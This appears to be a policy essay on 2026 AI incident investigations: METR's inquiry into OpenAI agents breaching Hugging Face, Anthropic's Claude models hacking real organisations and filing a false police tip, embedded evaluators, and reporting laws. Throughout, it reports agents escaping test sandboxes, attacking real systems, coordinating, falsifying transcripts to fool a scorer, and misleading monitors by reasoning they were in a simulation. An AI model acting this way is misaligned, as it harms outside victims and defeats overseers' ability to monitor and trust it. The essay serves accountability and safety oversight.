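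The agreement excluded questions about the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a recurrence. METR also did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training. The decision on 27 June to let the tests continue was therefore outside the scope of the questions METR could investigate, although it fell within the permitted dates.

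The researchers could not run the main model themselves. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the breach, and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and had to request each set of records. OpenAI agreed to several of these requests.

METR could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR had to paraphrase the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR marked many of the redactions in the text and stated at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. This is much better than silent editing, but readers still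 have to trust METR's judgement of what was important. OpenAI also gave feedback that led METR to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the records. It valued this use at about $400,000. Its independent analysis also depended on OpenAI to raise the limit on how much text METR could process per minute, and to switch off a safety filter that at first interfered with the analysis of hacking records.

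METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It writes that these considerations "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process", but stands by its substantive conclusions. The NTSB faces this problem less because carmakers cannot refuse an investigation.

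### How the findings changed as the data grew

METR's timeline of its inquiry shows how much an investigator's conclusions can depend on who selects the evidence.

| Visit | Records available | What METR could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | At first about 80 selected transcripts and 150,000 message-board entries; later about 200 more transcripts and all 1.2 million entries | Nothing with confidence |
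| 5–6 August | The same set of about 285 transcripts | Types of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, covering nearly all the agents on the main board | Who led which projects, how many agents attacked, and that some had falsified their records |

OpenAI had assembled the set of 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August METR proposed collecting a much broader set, but said it was willing to continue with the existing one if it could explain the limitations. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because gathering everything would take much longer.

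During the August 5–6 visit, METR tested how complete the set was. It took a random sample of 100 messages from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. It matched only three of the 15, or 20 per cent. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from about 4 to 48 per cent. OpenAI later searched more carefully and matched six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and concluded that the set held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

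METR had already warned in its draft of 7 August that it could be missing important events. OpenAI responded by offering a fuller set of transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR repeated its test on this set and traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had posted them. For six more it found the likely author but not the action, usually because part of the transcript was missing. The set therefore included the agents responsible for about 95 per cent or more of the activity on the board, but because of gaps in their transcripts it recorded only a little over 90 per cent of all activity there.

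The larger set changed METR's account of events as well as the numbers. METR had thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, was a stage in a project, but it was the name of an agent that had assigned work to many others. Once METR could link almost every message to its author, it could follow how this agent and others divided up the work. Some experiments might ruin the chances of passing the test for the agent that ran them, and for these they recruited agents that were almost out of time.

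METR also discovered during the final visit that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts. Having more data was probably not the only reason for the discovery. At least 96 of the 1,300 transcripts contained false output, so if these were evenly spread, about 20 would already have been in the set of 285. METR's first search for deception missed the false output, which it found only after following up and running a more specific search. If the inquiry had ended on 31 July as planned, readers of its findings might never have learned that some of the evidence was false.

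### Records altered by the agents

The agents falsified their transcripts to fool the scorer they imagined. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and to insert invented results. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have returned the word "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out more subtle cases, since a successful forgery would be hard to see.

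OpenAI's report, by contrast, says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate these records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". The two accounts may be compatible. METR found no case in which an agent had rewritten an earlier part of its transcript, and the steps an agent took to set up a forgery remained visible. The log may therefore have faithfully recorded a false output. But someone reading only OpenAI's report could reasonably conclude that investigators could take the transcripts at face value.

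Other gaps in the record were accidental. The agents' environments sometimes restarted, erasing records of recent activity. METR estimates that this removed 3 to 4 per cent of the records of what agents did after joining the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents again gained extensive control of the system that stored it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted or changed messages, but could not rule it out.

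A flight recorder is useful partly because the aircraft cannot alter its recordings. The black box that Winfield and colleagues proposed for robots would need the same protection if the robot ran on a capable AI model. The developer would have to record commands and results from outside the agent's environment, and preserve a copy as soon as it suspected an incident. Otherwise an investigator may have to rely on the agent's own records to decide whether it tampered with the evidence.

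### An analyst that had taken part

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so three people could not read them in six days. METR delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's publicly available models. Copies of the same model made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack.

The model made mistakes that METR did not notice for some time. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding label, but the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the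 first might have overstated the problem, because the agent had got approval from fellow attackers on the message board.

METR saw no evidence that the model deliberately lied, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. The researchers read selected passages themselves and could check some technical results against independent facts. For instance, the transcripts did not record when each action took place, so METR estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see the time. Its estimates for 20 actions were within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI supplied. There is no independent record of an agent's motives to check against, and the model's bias matters most there.

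Without AI, METR would have had to conduct a narrower inquiry or a much slower one. An easier safeguard would be to have another developer's model analyse a sample of the same transcripts. OpenAI might refuse to send its models' private reasoning to a competitor, but running an open-source model on OpenAI's premises would avoid that problem. That model might analyse the transcripts less well and could share some of the same biases, but human investigators could focus on the places where the two models disagreed.

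### A precedent with the main questions left out

METR concluded that OpenAI had been very forthcoming and that the exercise "sets a strong precedent" for independent investigations. METR has good grounds for the first claim, because OpenAI let outsiders read more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts while its own investigation was still running, and twice extended the inquiry when METR identified gaps. METR published its report on 26 August, about six weeks after the breach, whereas the NTSB took 20 months to report on the crash in Tempe.

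Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher and forecaster, criticised the scope for missing the most important part. Shlegeris did so even though Redwood had supplied one of the three investigators.

What METR left out supports them. The day before it agreed terms with OpenAI, METR had published a proposal for investigating what leads AI agents to misbehave. The first six questions of the OpenAI inquiry resembled questions in that proposal, but three other topics did not make it into the inquiry:

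- whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents
- whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training, and what could correct it.

To answer these questions, an investigator would need records of training and of earlier incidents, and a secure way to run the model in new situations. OpenAI had a good safety reason to lock the model away, because experiments with it might be risky. But locking it away permanently would prevent anyone from finding out what it would have done next. Keeping an encrypted copy for tightly controlled tests would be a sensible compromise.

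Even the full proposal concentrated on the behaviour of AI agents. An investigator like the NTSB would also have asked why staff allowed the tests to continue on 27 June, who approved their return on 7 July, and whether pressure to release the next model influenced either decision. METR read what the agents wrote to each other and learned much less about the company, while Cruise's lawyers, who read executives' messages to each other, found out much less about the car's design. Even an honest inquiry can miss many of the causes if it concentrates on either the technology or the company.

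OpenAI published an account of the training and the missed warnings, some of it embarrassing to the company, but nobody independent has confirmed that the account is complete. It also calls the breach an "outlier scenario", which is hard to reconcile with its evidence that similar behaviour had been growing in training since at least May. METR could not investigate whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

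The precedent is therefore better on openness than on independence, though much depends on which version other companies copy. The original plan provided for only two days, and METR eventually got nearly complete transcripts because OpenAI kept inviting it back. A company that copied the original plan could claim to be following OpenAI's example while giving investigators too little access to reach a reliable conclusion. What counts as normal access is already a practical matter, because METR has since agreed terms with Anthropic, another AI developer.

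### What OpenAI paused and changed

OpenAI took its most urgent steps before METR arrived. It stopped the ExploitGym tests on 19 July and blocked new ones the next day. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with the family of research models involved, and on 25 July it ended training and use of the main model and its derivatives. It also removed the package store from the research environment.

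Further pauses followed in August. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). The technical report and METR's report had come out two days earlier.

OpenAI's report also describes longer-term changes. The company is isolating risky tests more strictly, using separate layers of network controls so that one flaw does not open a route to the internet. It is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitors flag something worrying. OpenAI claims this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

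Faster alerts would not have been enough on 27 June, because an alert reached OpenAI's responders and they let the test continue. A new rule addresses this more directly by expecting on-call teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Unlike NASA before the *Challenger* launch, OpenAI now puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. This change is closer to double-loop learning than another repair to the package store would be. Its success will depend on whether staff still pause when doing so would delay an important model.

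These changes are hard to attribute to METR. OpenAI had its own investigators, an angry victim and a lot of public attention, and METR's terms excluded the plan to prevent a recurrence. METR's report covers what the agents did and makes no recommendations that OpenAI would have to accept or reject. OpenAI says the inquiry informed its own analysis, and METR's completeness test clearly led it to collect more evidence. Beyond that, the public record does not show which changes OpenAI would have made anyway.

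On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and sent queries to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites.

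The new incident is weak evidence against METR's inquiry, because it involved the kind of safeguard that METR was not allowed to assess. It also came less than four weeks after the reports, when OpenAI was still introducing several of the controls it had promised. The incident does suggest that those controls were incomplete or unreliable. The wider pause is equally weak evidence in METR's favour, since OpenAI may have been reacting to the new escape, the probing of government sites or outside pressure.

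A better test of learning would compare OpenAI's responses with the targets it set itself. On 27 June its staff knew about the agents' activity and let it continue, and in July they didn't connect the attack with their own tests until a week after it ended. An investigator of the September incident would want to know when the monitors first flagged the agent, when a person saw the alert, and who decided to stop the run. This would require the alert logs and interviews with the staff on duty, neither of which METR's terms covered in the summer.

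## Anthropic's review of its own incidents and its agreement with METR

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to look for similar events in its own test records. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. It later found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, as well as a false tip about an unsolved murder that Claude had sent to the Philadelphia police. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access close to that of its own staff, on better terms than METR had at OpenAI. They are embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer, and are at Anthropic with its consent.

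### A search prompted by a competitor

Anthropic began its review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and on 27 July it contacted the affected organisations. It published this account on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), when it had still not reached one of the three organisations.

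All the incidents took place in exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a flag. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of data.
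- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install software written in Python. The code was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

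Macrae admired aviation for responding this way to another company's discovery. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions and might never have noticed them. But the attacks dated back to April, and throughout that time Anthropic had held the transcripts that revealed them.

The first search was also incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR's inquiry, which had not yet begun, Anthropic found a set of test runs with internet access that it had overlooked. They contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic disclosed it on 9 September in a longer assessment of the incidents.

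Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including records of training and of many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Using Claude to review Claude's transcripts raises the same problem METR had when it used an OpenAI model to analyse OpenAI's agents. Anthropic tested a new monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning, on the three original incidents. The system would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also misled the monitor. The large search did find that attack again, so the reviewing model was not always misled, but it may have missed other cases that are still unknown.

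### How the explanation changed

Between July and September, Anthropic revised both the number of incidents and its explanation for them. In July it attributed them mainly to the faulty set-up, but in September it placed much more weight on the models' alignment, meaning how closely their behaviour matches what their developers intend.

| Anthropic's account on 30 July | Its account on 9 September |
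|---|---|
| Three incidents, the earliest in April | Four incidents, the earliest in January |
| Claude believed that the systems it attacked were part of the exercise | Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence against it |
| The incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment | The models showed two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning and recklessness |
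| The newest model stopped once it recognised that its target was real | The same model continued in most reruns, so its decision to stop may have been lucky |

The reruns used a technique called resampling. Researchers restart a model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after editing the evidence, and see whether it acts differently. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was on the real internet, it acknowledged possible harm more often but generally carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw individual results from the attack, without the earlier context, were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real.

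Anthropic conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. The July explanation also suited the company, since an open connection is easier to fix, and less alarming to customers, than a model that reasons its way into an attack. But a report published within ten days of the first search was bound to contain errors, and Anthropic corrected these within six weeks. Microsoft took about six months to correct its mistaken account of the 2023 email intrusion.

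Outsiders could not have made the correction, because only Anthropic could rerun its unreleased models or inspect their internal workings. But Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can test its interpretation of the most worrying case.

### New rules for testing

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes what the company had changed by the end of August. The company had paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and had stopped higher-risk training tasks for several weeks. It built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked every organisation testing unreleased models with weakened safeguards to check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, monitor runs as they happen and confirm that every task has a solution. (Impossible tasks had also contributed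 to the breach at Hugging Face.) It asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that there is no internet access can turn out to be false.

Anthropic admitted that its extensive earlier security work had overlooked testing, above all testing by outside partners. Since April, the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It had also been looking for flawed training tasks that rewarded cheating, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed its automated warnings as false alarms. Similarly, OpenAI's staff had received an alert on 27 June but let the tests continue.

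The September assessment offers a way to measure whether the changes do more than improve isolation. In a simulated exercise resembling the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30 per cent. Anthropic had not found a single root cause and warned that simulation results may not carry over to real systems. It also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no sign of misalignment this severe.

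### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on further cases of its models acting outside their intended purpose. In one case, a model wrote to a public authority and the incident still went unnoticed.

Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the form for tips, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, which quotes the report, explains that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but no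 one had told it not to submit forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later. It notified the police nine days later, on 7 October, and met them the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip, so a strict deadline for notifying victims would have shortened it by nine days at most. Avoiding the other 72 days would have required a person or automated monitor to check what the model was sending to real websites. The nine days are still hard to excuse, since Anthropic had contacted the organisations that Claude hacked within three days of identifying the incidents. The police were unlikely to discover the problem on their own, because the tip looked like something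 a member of the public might write.

The city's spam filter, not a safeguard of Anthropic's, caught the tip before it reached investigators, which makes the incident close to a near miss. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent time on it, or a relative of the victim might have heard of a new witness.

Anthropic ended the automated process when it discovered the tip, which suggests the process had stayed in use for four weeks after the company announced its new safeguards. Those safeguards focused on hacking tests and the most capable models, but the tip came from a small model doing a mundane task. Anthropic described the impact of the cases as minimal but warned that the same behaviour could do far more damage as models improve. It also informed the White House and said it would report new cases as it found them, according to Reporter.gr's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

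### METR's earlier work inside four companies

METR had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI before Anthropic disclosed any of these incidents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside the four companies might deliberately cause harm there. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and shared non-public evidence about how it controlled its agents.

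METR wrote a private report for each company and a public one covering all four. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a collection of METR's posts, the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

This cross-company exercise has an advantage over an inquiry at one developer, because a weakness found in several companies is unlikely to be one team's mistake. A company's refusal to take part can also be more noticeable. But the companies volunteered, and METR assessed a general risk over four weeks, so the exercise was no substitute for investigating a particular event.

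### The eight-week inquiry

Anthropic announced on 9 September that METR would investigate the four break-ins. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR's investigators. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary.

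These terms address some of the main weaknesses of METR's shorter and narrower inquiry at OpenAI. Access to earlier transcripts should let METR check whether the break-ins were part of a wider pattern. Interviews with employees could reveal why nobody checked the internet connection, or why no one read the transcripts for months, if METR chooses to ask about the company as well as its models.

An eight-week period starting at the announcement would have ended on 4 November. METR's list of its publications, *Updates*, runs to 5 November and includes no report on the break-ins. This is weak evidence that no report exists, because the list also omits METR's report on Hugging Face.

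### Six METR employees at Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced a broader arrangement that does not depend on a particular incident. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

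Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* gives three examples of these categories, which are the same kinds of information that CNA lists as off limits. If there are no other categories, Anthropic will have little to redact, because METR will rarely have seen the material.

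METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrowly scoped investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| 2 | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator can challenge publicly | None |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

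SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it may later give SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. A trial period is understandable when a company doesn't know an evaluator well, but the prospect of better terms gives the evaluator a reason to be agreeable.

The argument for embedding evaluators is that outsiders miss a lot when they have to ask for each set of records. At OpenAI, METR at first worked from transcripts that left out most of the relevant activity. An evaluator who can search internal systems does not need to know in advance what to request and can notice a near miss that nobody has classified as an incident. An evaluator who is already embedded when an incident occurs can also ask for records before anyone deletes them.

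In March, a METR employee on a shorter placement found several new vulnerabilities after spending three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems. Anthropic could fix these before an agent exploited them, whereas outside investigators usually arrive after a failure.

Security specialists disagreed about whether six people are enough. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomed "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied in the same article that six people cannot audit a company of this kind, because they will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. Both views could be right, since six people may well find serious problems, but if they reported none, that would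 be poor evidence that none exist.

### What a redaction can remove

METR's right to comment on Anthropic's redactions has worked in different ways this year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and assessed five redactions individually. It thought that revealing the material would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also pointed out that Anthropic had labelled one passage as intellectual property when it was only commercially sensitive.

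The redactions in METR's report of 5 November were much more damaging. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, using internal data and interviews with staff. It estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. But METR wrote that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted", as quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on the blog thezvi.

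Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions by saying that an exact account of what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster. This is a serious argument, because publishing such details could increase the risk METR was studying. However, Anthropic itself decided how much to remove, weeks before a planned public sale of its shares.

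This project began before the embedding agreement and is separate from that agreement and from the inquiry into the break-ins. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, according to a German version of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The embedded team's narrower categories for redaction would be a real improvement, but they will be tested harder when METR wants to publish something that is both important to safety and valuable to competitors. A third party, such as a government institute with security clearance, could help resolve a dispute over redactions by reading the removed passages and stating publicly whether they support METR's conclusions.

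The November report may still have some influence. Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy. McCandlish promised that the company would publish its analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to that policy. No outside body can require Anthropic to act on either assessment.

### The comparison with bank examiners

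Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. The physical set-up is similar, but bank inspectors have powers that METR lacks. Under American law, federal examiners can inspect a bank's affairs thoroughly and question its officers under oath. Their agencies can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its managers, and the bank cannot end an examination because it dislikes the findings.

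METR can publish, which gives it one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Legal powers do not guarantee action. Before Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, Federal Reserve supervisors had identified serious weaknesses, but the Fed's own review found that they had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute had tested the company's models before, and a month earlier it had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in one of its tests. Whatever Anthropic's reasons, an evaluator that can lose access to the next model has reason to fear publishing a harsh report on the current one.

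Money is a lesser concern. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares or receive funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR relies on free use of the companies' models, but it takes no payment from them for its evaluations and raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

METR's staff time is probably scarcer. Between late September and early November, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, two reviews of Anthropic's risk report and a test of OpenAI's monitoring, when it was also due to be investigating the break-ins. Few other organisations have the skills to take over some of this work. The companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, to protect trade secrets, according to The Indian Express' *Behind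 AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Under such a rule, METR would need more people to do the same work, and comparisons like the Frontier Risk Report would be harder to make.

The companies also have reason to ask how well METR protects what it learns. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it considered near misses. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and responded by spending more on security. Working on Anthropic's laptops should keep much of the company's confidential material off METR's systems, but it could also let Anthropic see what the evaluators read.

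### What OpenAI and the other signatories have promised

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". A Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express reported that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic appeared to have softened its position in some of the talks by 8 October, a week before it announced its agreement with METR.

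Both companies disputed this description. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said that it sought only the removal of confidential information, not approval of whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The wording of the contracts will matter more than either statement, and one contract that Reuters saw could prevent an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

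OpenAI has also promised to admit embedded evaluators. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. The test was useful because it examined the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, which METR's terms in the summer had excluded. But it was short and covered only one system, and it did not give METR the continuing access it has at Anthropic.

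In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump that provides for internal controls and an external auditor. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It also lacks clear instructions on how the independent reviews should work, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies.

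METR made more specific proposals the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews may be the hardest of these to obtain, since the companies have discussed having their own employees observe embedded evaluators at work. An engineer explaining why a team ignored a warning would probably say less with a colleague in the room.

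Even these proposals let the company choose its evaluator. The accord would secure independent audits only if someone else appointed the auditor or at least set minimum terms for access and publication. As it stands, a company could plausibly claim to have kept its promise by hiring a firm on the terms of Anthropic's lowest tier, which let the company decide whether the report is published.

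## What reporting laws and official guidance require

METR can examine Anthropic's systems only while Anthropic agrees. Reporting laws apply without a company's consent, but only to events that fit their definitions. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents to a public authority. California officials concluded that their law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, although OpenAI notified the EU authorities. Guidance that three American agencies published in October 2026 clearly covers such events, but it is voluntary.

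### Four duties to report

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies the act's much shorter reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's law.

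The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds detailed deadlines. Article 73 covers providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Sidhu and colleagues set out the Article 73 deadlines.

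| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55) | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What companies must report | "Critical safety incidents" | The same, with California's definition | "Serious incidents" and possible remedies | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 10 for a death; 15 otherwise |
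| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national market regulator where the incident happened |
| Who else may read it | Other state bodies and the federal government, if officials pass it on; the public gets a yearly anonymised summary | The public gets the office's annual report | No general right for the public or other developers | No general right for the public or other developers |
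| Who must investigate | Nobody; the office must "review" the report | No independent investigator | The company, under the code | The company, in cooperation with the regulator |

In July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the EU's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so in practice companies will not have to report under it until those rules take effect. The law did not delay the duties of general-purpose model developers, which have applied since August 2025.

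The American reports can be very short. SB 53 requires the date, why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same items for New York. A company could comply without explaining why the incident happened. The EU code calls for considerably more, including the company's own root cause analysis.

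SB 53 and both EU duties start the reporting deadline when the company learns of the incident, so none of them would have shortened the time Anthropic took to notice the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

### The Hugging Face breach under California's definition

Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the first three are easy to apply to the breach.

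- **Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury.** The weights are the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The breach injured nobody, so this clause would not apply even if the agents had reached any weights.
- **Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.** SB 53 defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. The agents did carry out a cyberattack and evade control, but nobody has reported damage on that scale.
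- **Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury.** OpenAI had lost control of its agents, but again they injured nobody.

The fourth kind, which requires no injury, is a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

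California's SB 53 has an exemption for tests meant to provoke deception. It does not obviously cover OpenAI's test, which OpenAI designed to measure hacking, even though the agents also deceived. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the text is narrower than that.

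There is also some evidence of deception. METR found that agents had falsified parts of their transcripts to fool an automated scorer that they expected to check their work. OpenAI could argue that the scorer did not exist, so the agents subverted nothing, and that it found no effect on the logs its monitors see. The state could reply that the clause does not require the deception to succeed.

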